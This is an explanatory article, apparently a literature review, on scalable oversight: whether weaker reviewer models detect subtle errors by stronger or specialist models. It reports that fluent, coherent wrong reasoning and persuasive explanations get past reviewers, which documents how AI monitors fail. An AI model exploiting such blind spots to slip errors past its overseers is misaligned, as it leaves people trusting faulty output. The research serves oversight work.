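# Can general-purpose reviewer models catch subtle errors made by specialist models?

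## What is being asked, and how review is measured

A reviewer model is an AI system that reads the output of another AI system, the generator, and accepts it, rejects it or points out an error in it. Developers use reviewers to check mathematical proofs, program code, clinical notes and legal text, often in volumes too large for human staff to read. Reviews are harder to trust when the generator is a specialist model, one with more skill in some field than the reviewer, because the reviewer may lack the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

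A 2024 research paper from Google contains a mistake of this sort. The paper introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, and presented a brain scan in which the model had found an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood). The phrase looks normal to a layperson, but a neurologist would reject it because no such structure exists. It combines the names of the basal ganglia, which help control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but an outside neurologist, Bryan Moore, caught the error. Google calls it a misspelling that the model learned from its training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thinks a hallucination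 is more likely.

It hardly matters for review who is right. The phrase is a subtle error because it leaves the text fluent and consistent, so finding it takes either knowledge of the field or a full check of the reasoning.

### Why models review models

The most obvious reason to use models as reviewers is the volume of work to review. AI conferences now receive more submissions than careful referees can handle, and Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe referees who increasingly use language models to manage the load. Most of these conferences now let referees use models for help with writing if they disclose it. Hospitals face a similar problem with their records. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, note that manual review of clinical notes is slow, inconsistent and unable to keep up with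 the growing amount of documentation.

Review also happens inside AI systems. A generator can produce dozens of candidate solutions to one problem, and a reviewer can discard the bad ones before anyone reads them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies reviewers in this role.

The question also matters to safety researchers. If AI systems come to do work that even experts struggle to check, people will need a way for a weaker judge to oversee a stronger system, a problem called scalable oversight. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of annotated errors for this kind of research. It points out that most earlier studies focused on whether the judge reached the right verdict, with far less attention to whether it had found the actual flaw. A reviewer can reject a wrong answer on mistaken grounds, and there is little reason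 to expect that luck to hold on harder problems.

### What counts as a specialist

The traditional way to make a specialist model is to fine-tune a general-purpose one, which means training it further on material from one field. One example is MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general-purpose models on tasks with medical images and lost only a little general skill. Running its smallest version cost about one five-hundredth as much as running the most expensive model in the comparison.

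Tools, as well as training, can give a model a specialist's advantage. A general-purpose model with access to a case-law database, a proof checker or a drug reference can outperform an identical model without them. Laboratories may also have unreleased models that are unusually strong in one field, such as mathematics, and outsiders who want to check those models' output must then use a weaker reviewer.

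Leading general-purpose models can know more than fine-tuned specialists, and in medicine, where the evidence is best, they often do. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. On tasks with checkable answers, general-purpose models from the large companies took the first five places, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. On open-ended tasks it came third, behind two versions of GPT-5. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities, where GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and Baichuan M3, again the best medical model, scored 25.6%.

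These rankings compare large models with smaller ones, so they do not show that specialist training is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own similar result, noting that the systems differ in scale and generation as well as in specialization. When Warner and colleagues compared medical models with their base models, the medical versions did better in almost every comparison. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exception in a single model family, where a medically fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters was worse at medical jargon than its general-purpose counterpart and more overconfident about it.

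Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* that general-purpose and specialist models working together outperformed either kind alone on three clinical decision tasks.

We therefore learn very little from the label "specialist", since a leading general-purpose model may well be better at medicine than the small medical model it reviews. It matters more whether the generator has something the reviewer lacks, and what that is.

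### Three gaps between generator and reviewer

An ability gap exists when the reviewer is worse at solving problems overall than the model it reviews. Researchers can measure this gap directly by giving both models the same problems and comparing their pass rates. Zhou and colleagues define the pass rate as the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt, and estimate it from 64 attempts per problem.

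A knowledge gap is narrower. The reviewer may reason well but lacks facts or conventions of the field that the generator has. The "basilar ganglia" error is an example, because a good logician who had never studied anatomy would miss it.

Finally, the two models may differ in access to tools or information. The generator may have searched a database, run a program or read the patient's full record, while the reviewer sees only the finished text. If a note gives a potassium level of 5.9 but the laboratory reported 3.9, medical knowledge alone will not reveal the error to a reviewer that cannot open the laboratory report.

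Access to reference texts can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. Yan and colleagues had models answer new medical cases from January 2026 twice, first from memory and then with medical texts retrieved by a search system. Every model improved. Qwen3-14B, a small general-purpose model, gained the most, rising from 8.7% to 15.5%, but it remained far behind GPT-5.2, which rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%.

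The same study suggests why looking things up has limits. Yan and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, sort the leading systems' worst failures by cause. Missing or outdated knowledge caused at most 8% of them. Between 35% and 48% came from failing to fit medical facts to the particular patient, for example by not accounting for other illnesses or reasons to avoid a drug. The study tested answering questions rather than reviewing answers, so it can only hint at what a reviewer would do with the same texts, but it does suggest that not every error in a specialized field comes from a missing fact.

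Most experiments on review vary ability, probably because it is the easiest difference to vary. The researcher needs only problems with known answers and a range of weaker and stronger models. Very few experiments pair a true domain specialist with a general-purpose reviewer. Results about ability may not carry over to models that reason equally well but differ in what they know, so each case below is labeled with the gap it tests.

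### Is checking easier than solving?

There is a reasonable argument that a weaker reviewer can check a stronger model's work, because some answers are easier to verify than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of case "verification asymmetry" and give an example from convex optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of certain well-behaved functions. A solver can provide a dual certificate, a short piece of extra evidence that lets a checker confirm that no better solution exists. If most expert work were like this, a modest reviewer could supervise a far stronger generator.

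The opposing intuition is that checking facts is hard because calculation can't expose a false one, such as the existence of the "basilar ganglia." A reader can recognize a false fact only by knowing the true one or by looking it up, and they will look it up only if they suspect an error. Subtle errors are dangerous because they raise little suspicion.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how much of the evidence an answer includes. A factorization includes all of it. A mathematical proof includes most of it in principle, but a reviewer has to follow every step and can easily miss a single plausible but invalid step among fifty. Program code provides a different kind of evidence, since a reviewer can run it. A diagnosis or a statement about the law usually rests on sources outside the text. A weaker reviewer's chances of success should therefore vary a great deal by field,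 and improve wherever the generator can supply something checkable along with its answer.

### Planted errors and natural errors

To test a reviewer, researchers need outputs with known errors. They can plant errors in correct text or collect natural errors, which a model or person made while trying to be right.

Planting errors takes little effort and gives the experimenter control. Teo and colleagues used this method to test systems that review scientific papers. They had a language model map each of 257 papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The model then rewrote a passage at each available distance from a main claim in this network so that the passage contradicted the rest of the paper. This produced 1,164 altered papers with errors of graded severity. Because the errors were new, a reviewer could not find corrections online, although it could in principle have looked up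 the original paper and compared the two versions.

The drawback is that planted errors can make a passage read oddly, so a reviewer might catch it without understanding what is wrong with it. When human raters examined 50 of these contradictions, they judged that 34% did not flow coherently from sentence to sentence and that 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Recchia and colleagues took more care with part of their collection, asking experts, most of them with doctorates, to rework flawed solutions to science questions until a non-expert could easily believe them, even with time to search the internet.

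Planting errors also distorts the count of false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of cross-model review, a generator model inserted 150 errors into 30 documents, and only those 150 counted as correct findings. If a reviewer found a genuine defect that was already in a document, it was scored as a false alarm.

Natural errors lack the traces that deliberately inserted errors can leave, and they are closer to what a reviewer will meet in use. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) was an early attempt to build a test from them. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, consists of mistakes that language models made on tasks chosen so that human annotators could agree on whether a response was wrong. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on people to find and label every error first. This is slow and expensive, especially in fields where errors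 are hardest to see, and any response whose errors the annotators miss is labeled correct.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

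Published papers use other names for these quantities, and the same name can mean opposite things because papers differ in what they count as a "positive". Zhou and colleagues count a correct answer as positive, while Zhang and Beheshti count an error as positive, as in medical testing.

| | Zhou and colleagues (positive = correct answer) | Zhang and Beheshti (positive = error) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true negative rate | sensitivity, or recall |
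| False alarm rate | 1 − true positive rate | 1 − specificity |
| Wrong output that the reviewer accepts | false positive | false negative |
| Correct output that the reviewer rejects | false negative | false positive |

Suppose a specialist model produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each have a false alarm rate of 5%, so each wrongly flags 45 of the 900 correct answers. One detects 70% of the errors and the other detects 20%. A third reviewer accepts every answer.

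| | 70% detection | 20% detection | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers missed | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 30 of 885 (3.4%) | 80 of 935 (8.6%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 70 of 115 (61%) | 20 of 65 (31%) | no flags |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 87.5% | 90% |

The stronger reviewer cuts the error rate among accepted answers by about two thirds. The weaker one lowers it only from 10% to 8.6%, and more than two in three of its flags are false. Both detection rates are plausible, since Zhou and colleagues saw drops of roughly this size when the same reviewer went from checking weak generators to checking strong ones. *ProReviewer* (2026) is another reference point for the lower rate. On 115 scientific papers with one planted error each, three AI review systems built on a large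 general-purpose model caught between 15% and 21% of the errors, and the study's own system caught 27%.

The share of flags that are real also depends on how often the generator errs. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the stronger reviewer would catch 7 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be real. This is a problem when reviewing specialist models, because a good specialist is seldom wrong.

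A reviewer's detection and false alarm rates also depend on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests how well models detect that a chain of reasoning has left out a necessary step. With a generic prompt, the detection rate was 31%. A prompt that listed the possible kinds of error raised it to 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. In the pool of 1,000 answers above, switching from the second prompt to the third would catch 11 more errors but raise 270 more false alarms.

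### How a single score can mislead

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most familiar measure of a reviewer's performance, but it can be misleading when most of the answers are correct. As the last row of the table shows, the reviewer that accepts everything scores 90%, higher than the one that finds 20 real errors.

Many papers report F1 instead. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flags that are real errors, with recall (R), which is the detection rate when errors count as positive:

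F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 penalizes a reviewer that never flags anything, but it can overrate one that flags everything. Suppose half of the texts in a test contain an error. A reviewer that flags every text provides no information, yet it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, which gives it an F1 of 2/3. On the same test, the reviewer with 20% detection and 5% false alarms has a precision of 0.8 but an F1 of 0.32, less than half as high.

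Zhang and Beheshti found that Gemma 3-4B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 94% of clinical notes that contained an error and 93% of notes that did not. It was still among the three best models by F1 on one of their test sets.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted. It is harder to inflate in this way because any reviewer that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Zhang and Beheshti use a stricter measure, the both-correct rate, which gives credit only when a reviewer correctly judges both a faulty note and its corrected version.

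Even a sound summary score may not show what kinds of mistakes a reviewer tends to make. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines models that check whether an AI agent's work meets a list of requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were all strong at this, but their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some reviewers were permissive and others strict. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often failed work for not meeting optional conditions.

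## Fifteen models checking one another's answers

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of an ability gap between generator and reviewer by having 15 language models solve the same problems. Each model then judged every model's answers, including its own, which made 225 pairings. The reviewer was far weaker than the generator in some pairings and far stronger in others.

Anyone can download 14 of the 15 models. These 14 belong to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and have between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A name such as Qwen2.5-72B includes the model's size, in this case 72 billion parameters. The fifteenth model is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

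The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on 14 disciplines. The remaining 901 were reasoning problems, which included logic puzzles, short arguments to analyze and graduate-level science questions. Every problem had a known correct answer, which the researchers used for scoring but did not show to the reviewers.

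### How the experiment worked

The 64 attempts that each model made at each problem came to more than four million answers. A model's average pass rate over all problems in an area is the study's measure of ability. The same data give a measure of difficulty. If p_G(x) is the pass rate of generator G on problem x, and there are n generators, then

d(x) = (1/n) Σ p_G(x)

A problem that the models solve in 90% of attempts is easy by this measure, and one they solve in 10% is hard.

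Reviewers judged 8 of the 64 answers, 4 correct and 4 wrong where the model had produced enough of each. A reviewer received the problem and one answer, including its reasoning, then wrote an explanation followed by a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

Strong models make most of their errors on hard problems, so simply comparing how often reviewers caught each generator's errors would have mixed up the generator's skill with the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated detection rates only on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer from each of the 15 generators, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

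### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

Detection rates fell steeply as the generators improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the reviewers showed this decline in all three areas.

The rate of false alarms, where a reviewer rejects a correct answer, changed much less. Most reviewers accepted more than 70% of correct answers regardless of which model had written them, and almost all correct answers from the strongest generators. Reviewers were thus more lenient toward strong generators, which slightly reduced false alarms but let through a much larger share of wrong answers.

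The 17% figure may be unusually low because both models in that pairing are Qwen models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers tend to accept errors from models similar to themselves. Similarity cannot explain the whole pattern, though, since reviewers from other families also did worse as the generators improved.

A strong generator can still be the better choice, because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. If the reviewer catches 68% of the weak model's errors and 17% of the strong model's, it misses 16 errors from the weak model and about 8 from the strong one. Review removes 34 of the weak model's errors but fewer than 2 of the strong model's, so the strong model's accepted answers are reliable almost entirely because the model made few errors before review.

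### Why coherent mistakes get through

Zhou and colleagues explain the result by the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, which a reader can notice without knowing the right answer. Strong models are more likely to make one mistake early and then reason correctly from it, which produces a coherent solution with a wrong result.

In one example, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 contain two odd numbers and one contains two 2s. These 26 pairs have even sums, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

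Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly and noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the reviewer, spotted the contradiction, worked out the correct answer of 13/18 and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It stated that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, which overlooks the pair of 2s. The rest of its solution was consistent with that error and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B went through the solution step by step, repeated the false statement as correct and accepted the answer.

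The reviewer could solve this problem, since it had done so when judging the other solution. It failed here because it followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the cases itself. One possible remedy is to make the reviewer solve the problem before it reads the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt that required this and another that asked for a step-by-step check, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge mathematics answers from all 15 generators. Under both prompts, the detection rate still fell as the generators got stronger.

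To see whether the example was typical, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary facts, and solutions that never reached a final answer. Such errors were less common in wrong answers from more capable generators.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the analysis compares different generators, and strong and weak generators differ in many ways besides their surface errors. GPT-4.1-mini, itself a kind of reviewer, may also overlook contradictions in a polished solution, as the other reviewers do. A firmer test would be to check whether reviewers catch a single generator's wrong answers more often when those answers contain surface errors.

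### When a better reviewer helps

Averaged over all problems, better problem solvers were better reviewers, and the relationship was nearly linear. Lu and colleagues found the same link in a parallel study of 37 models. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty and compared each reviewer's pass rate with its balanced accuracy, they found large differences between easy and hard problems.

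On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts overall, better solvers were also better reviewers, with a correlation above 0.9. The gains were modest, however. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the mathematics problems in this range and reviewed answers with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with roughly 70% for a model that solved about half of them.

On hard mathematics problems, models that were better at solving the problems were little better at checking answers. On problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as reviewers. On hard knowledge and reasoning problems, balanced accuracy stayed flat as solving ability rose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a reviewer must reach a certain level of competence before its verdicts become reliable,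 and that none of these models had reached it.

On the easiest mathematics problems, both Qwen2.5-7B and the much stronger Qwen3-32B solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy in checking answers differed by about 10 points. So a model that can solve a problem may still fail to recognize a wrong solution to it, as the example of the primes also showed.

These results imply that a developer can gain only a limited amount by paying for a better reviewer. In one test, Zhou and colleagues used reviewers as filters, discarding every answer the reviewer rejected and measuring the pass rate among the rest. GPT-4o was generally a better filter than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the generators got stronger. For the strong generator in this test, filtering raised the pass rate by at most about 10 points with either reviewer. On the reasoning problems, both reviewers caught fewer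 than half of this generator's errors, and the small Qwen model caught more than GPT-4o.

Filtering helped most when the generator was weak to middling. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's pass rate was 10.3 points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Filtering is therefore more useful for getting cheap answers to ordinary problems than for checking a model that is already better than the alternatives.

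### Why reviewers reject correct answers

Reviewers rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but the rate at which they caught errors showed no consistent trend.

The main reason seems to be that reviewers solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem their own solution is often wrong, so a correct answer looks like a mistake. In one of the study's examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. Two of the six balls Bob picks from have the same color, and the bags end up with the same contents if he moves either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right. GPT-4o rejected that answer and gave 1/5, although it had argued that only one of the six balls would work, which implies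 1/6.

GPT-4.1-mini then searched a large sample of GPT-4o's reviews for cases like this. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a mistake in the reviewer's own solution. Such mistakes are a major cause of false alarms, but more than half of the false alarms in this set remain unexplained. Some may involve mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed. Giving the reviewer a correct reference answer would remove this cause, since the reviewer would no longer depend on its own solution.

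A reviewer that compares answers in this way can do worse than chance. For example, a reviewer that always picks a wrong option on three-option questions rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. When the generator is also wrong, both models have picked from the same two wrong options. If they choose independently, they agree half the time, and the reviewer then accepts the error. It therefore detects 50% of errors and has a false alarm rate of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on their hardest reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

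Reviewers can also reject a correct answer because they do not follow the conventions of the task, and specialized fields have many such conventions. In one logic puzzle, a premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the premises rules out an animal being both. Llama-3.1-8B gave this answer. Qwen2.5-72B called the reasoning mostly correct but insisted on "no", the answer that general knowledge about animals suggests. Its mistake came more from misunderstanding how formal logic treats unstated facts than from poor reasoning.

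### What the study can tell us about specialists

All 15 models are general-purpose, so they differ in ability but not in specialist training. If a specialist surpasses its reviewer only in knowledge, its errors could be harder to catch, because the reviewer lacks the relevant facts, or easier, because the specialist's reasoning is no more polished than the reviewer's. The experiment cannot show which is true. Its knowledge questions come closest to testing this, but they are college-level multiple choice, and the models that did best on them are also better overall.

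The study also scores only final answers, so a reviewer gets full credit for rejecting a wrong answer for a mistaken reason, the problem Recchia and colleagues raised about earlier research.

Most of the models date from 2024 and the newest from 2025, so they are far behind those now in use. Zhou and colleagues checked in two ways whether the findings would carry over to better models. They repeated the main mathematics experiments with Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times as large as any other open model in the study, and found the same patterns. They also tested two reasoning models, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that write out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. The extra reasoning brought one improvement, as these reviewers caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, while difficulty had made no consistent difference for the other reviewers. But their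 detection rates still fell as the generators got stronger.

### Tests with newer models

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication with a different set of models. Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) reviewed answers from seven generators, three of them small open models and four much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The reviewers judged each answer twice. The first time, they saw only the question and the answer and could reason briefly. The second time, they also saw the generator's explanation and had to give a verdict at once.

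This design isolates the effect of the explanation. The table shows results for wrong answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, averaged over the three reviewers. The middle column covers errors that a reviewer had missed when it saw the answer alone, and the last column covers errors that it had caught.

| Generator | Accuracy on MMLU | Rejected after explanation, if missed before | Rejected after explanation, if caught before |
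|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |

Explanations from the small models often led a reviewer to notice an error it had missed. Those from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 almost never did, and usually led the reviewer to accept an error it had already caught. The test itself may explain part of this effect, since the reviewers had no room to reason the second time. But that limit applied to every generator's answers, so it does not explain why reviewers accepted the stronger models' errors so much more often.

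Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency on most of their other benchmarks, with some exceptions. Reviewers caught most of Llama4-Maverick's errors on competition mathematics, for example, and did well with Qwen3's errors on a test of common misconceptions. The results for easy mathematics are the least reliable, because the strongest models got only 2% to 7% of those problems wrong. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues also did not limit their comparison to problems that all the generators had gotten wrong, so some of the decline could come from stronger models failing on harder questions.

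Zhu and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. One stage trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. Before this stage, explanations helped reviewers catch 71.7% of the school-arithmetic errors they had missed from the answer alone. Afterward, the figure was 60.2%. The researchers suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones. The model also made fewer errors after this stage, so the remaining ones may have been harder to catch.

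Evidence from other tasks suggests that current reviewers, too, catch errors from some sources more often than errors from others. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models detect fake references in bibliographies. Two reviewers caught 72% to 73% of the fakes GPT-5.1 had written and 87% to 94% of those the researchers had made by altering real references.

However, stronger models are not always lenient reviewers. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, to write programs that check the work of AI agents. These programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The benchmark does not vary the strength of the generator, so it does not contradict the earlier findings. It shows that the balance between missed errors and false alarms depends heavily on the form of the review.

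### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

Reviewers may be less able to catch errors that come from gaps in knowledge. Lu and colleagues compared nine kinds of task and found that review improved results more in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on factual recall. Their explanation is that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it. If this were strictly true, a reviewer could catch a specialist's false statement only when it could have given the correct one itself.

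*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that reviewers can sometimes do better than this. A person may recognize a name on a list without being able to recall it, and language models have a similar ability. During training, they can often judge correctly whether Paris is the capital of France before they can answer "What is the capital of France?"

The researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as a drug called "Hoibalbali" curing a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models, ranging from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on them. After every pass through the sentences, they tested whether each model could state the fact, confirm it and reject a false version. The test questions never appeared in the training material.

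For a while, all eight models could tell true statements from false ones well above chance but could recall almost none of the facts. With further training, recall usually caught up.

Recognition also outlasted recall when the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then leveled off, at a higher point in the larger models.

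The same pattern appears in leading commercial models. Davidson and colleagues could not control what these had learned, so they used real facts that differ in how much people write about them. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, a model had to state it, confirm the true value and reject a slightly altered one. The results fell into three ranges:

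- Where coverage was very thin, as with old lottery draws, models could neither state the facts nor reliably tell true values from false ones.
- With moderate coverage, they recognized many facts that they could not state. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.
- With heavy coverage, as with recent stock index values, they could do both.

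This suggests that a general-purpose reviewer might have a good chance of checking a specialist's facts when they are common enough to have left some trace in its training, even if it could not have produced them. It would have little chance with facts that appear only in the specialist's own sources. This is an inference, because Davidson and colleagues did not have their models review a specialist's work. Their test was also easier than real review in one respect, since each question identified the one statement that might be false. A reviewer reading a long report has to work out which statements to doubt.

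Two kinds of false statement were especially hard to reject, the first being statements that used to be true. When the researchers trained their models on a new version of an invented fact, the models began to state the new version but still confirmed the old one. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the weekly Billboard song charts. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in a given week, they were less likely to reject it if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. A reviewer could likewise confirm an outdated drug dose or legal rule, because its training material will usually contain the old version but seldom a notice that it no longer applies.

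The other kind of subtle error is a statement that is nearly right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well Gemma 3 27B could tell wrong answers to trivia questions from right ones. The measure, d′, is zero for a judge that is guessing. It was 5.08 for wrong answers unrelated to the question, 3.07 for mildly plausible ones and 2.57 for the most plausible. At these values, a judge with no bias toward either verdict would be right more than 99%, about 94% and about 90% of the time, respectively.

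More reasoning does not fill gaps in knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 from low to medium, it could still state 45% of the facts. It accepted more of the true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%). The drop in rejections was larger for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, from 54% to 43%. No model ever declined to judge a statement, even though GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest, refused most requests to state the less widely covered facts itself.

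## Errors annotated by experts in five fields

Zhou and colleagues scored only a reviewer's verdicts. FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, also lets researchers check the reviewer's reasons, because experts have marked or described the errors in most of its flawed solutions. Four of its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics and code. The fifth, CELS, covers surgery, law and Lojban, a little-known constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic.

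Recchia and colleagues gave every reviewer the same fixed set of solutions, so their experiment has no single gap between generator and reviewer. Surgery, law and Lojban depend heavily on specialist knowledge, while mathematics and code depend more on reasoning.

### How the errors arose

The table counts only the items that experts judged reliable enough to use.

| Dataset | Usable items | Origin of the solutions and their errors |
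|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 solutions | Models answered exam questions and made natural errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 382 solutions | Experts wrote the flawed solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 190 solutions | Models wrote both the correct and the flawed solutions |
| Python650 (code) | 1,266 arguments | Models argued for and against 633 programs |
| CELS Surgery | 212 solutions, 2,282 sentences | Models wrote four solutions per question |
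| CELS Lojban | 120 solutions, 1,218 sentences | Models wrote four solutions per question |
| CELS Law | 40 solutions, 522 sentences | Models wrote four solutions per question |

The medical questions are exam questions from the MedQA collection, and the researchers picked ones that GPT-4 got wrong. Several clinicians then judged the models' solutions. The science errors are planted, and experts worked to make them convincing. When models planted the errors, experts reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them.

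In the CELS parts, experts labeled every sentence separately. Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which the experts reached no majority. They also set aside about 30% of the medical solutions and 38% of the Lojban ones as unreliable. These exclusions make the scores more trustworthy but remove some of the unclear cases a reviewer would meet in practice.

### Detecting an error and naming it

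A reviewer in this experiment reads a question and a solution, decides whether the solution is correct or flawed, and describes any error it finds. Recchia and colleagues score the verdict and the description separately. A Claude Sonnet model scores the description by deciding whether it identifies the same problem as the expert's description. In mathematics and science, the reviewer has to find the first error in the solution, while in the CELS parts it judges one sentence at a time.

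The verdict scores are F1 scores with correct solutions as the positive class, the reverse of the earlier definition. A reviewer that accepts everything therefore gets a substantial score. We can calculate this score from the number of correct and flawed items in each test, and the table includes it for comparison. No single model is best in every column.

| Test | F1 if accepting everything | F1, best model | F1, expert | Flaws named, best model | Flaws named, expert |
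|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.67 | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Programs | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

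The top F1 is 0.94 for both surgery and the medical exam questions, but the medical result is much more impressive because most of the surgery sentences were correct, and accepting all of them would have scored 0.81. Models did worst on the science questions on both measures.

GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was clearly worse at naming the flaws. Scoring only the verdicts would have hidden this difference.

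A simple model shows why a right verdict is weak evidence of competence. Suppose a reviewer recognizes the real flaw in a share r of flawed solutions. In every other case, whether the solution is flawed or correct, it raises a mistaken objection with probability f. Then

detection rate = r + (1 − r)f

false alarm rate = f

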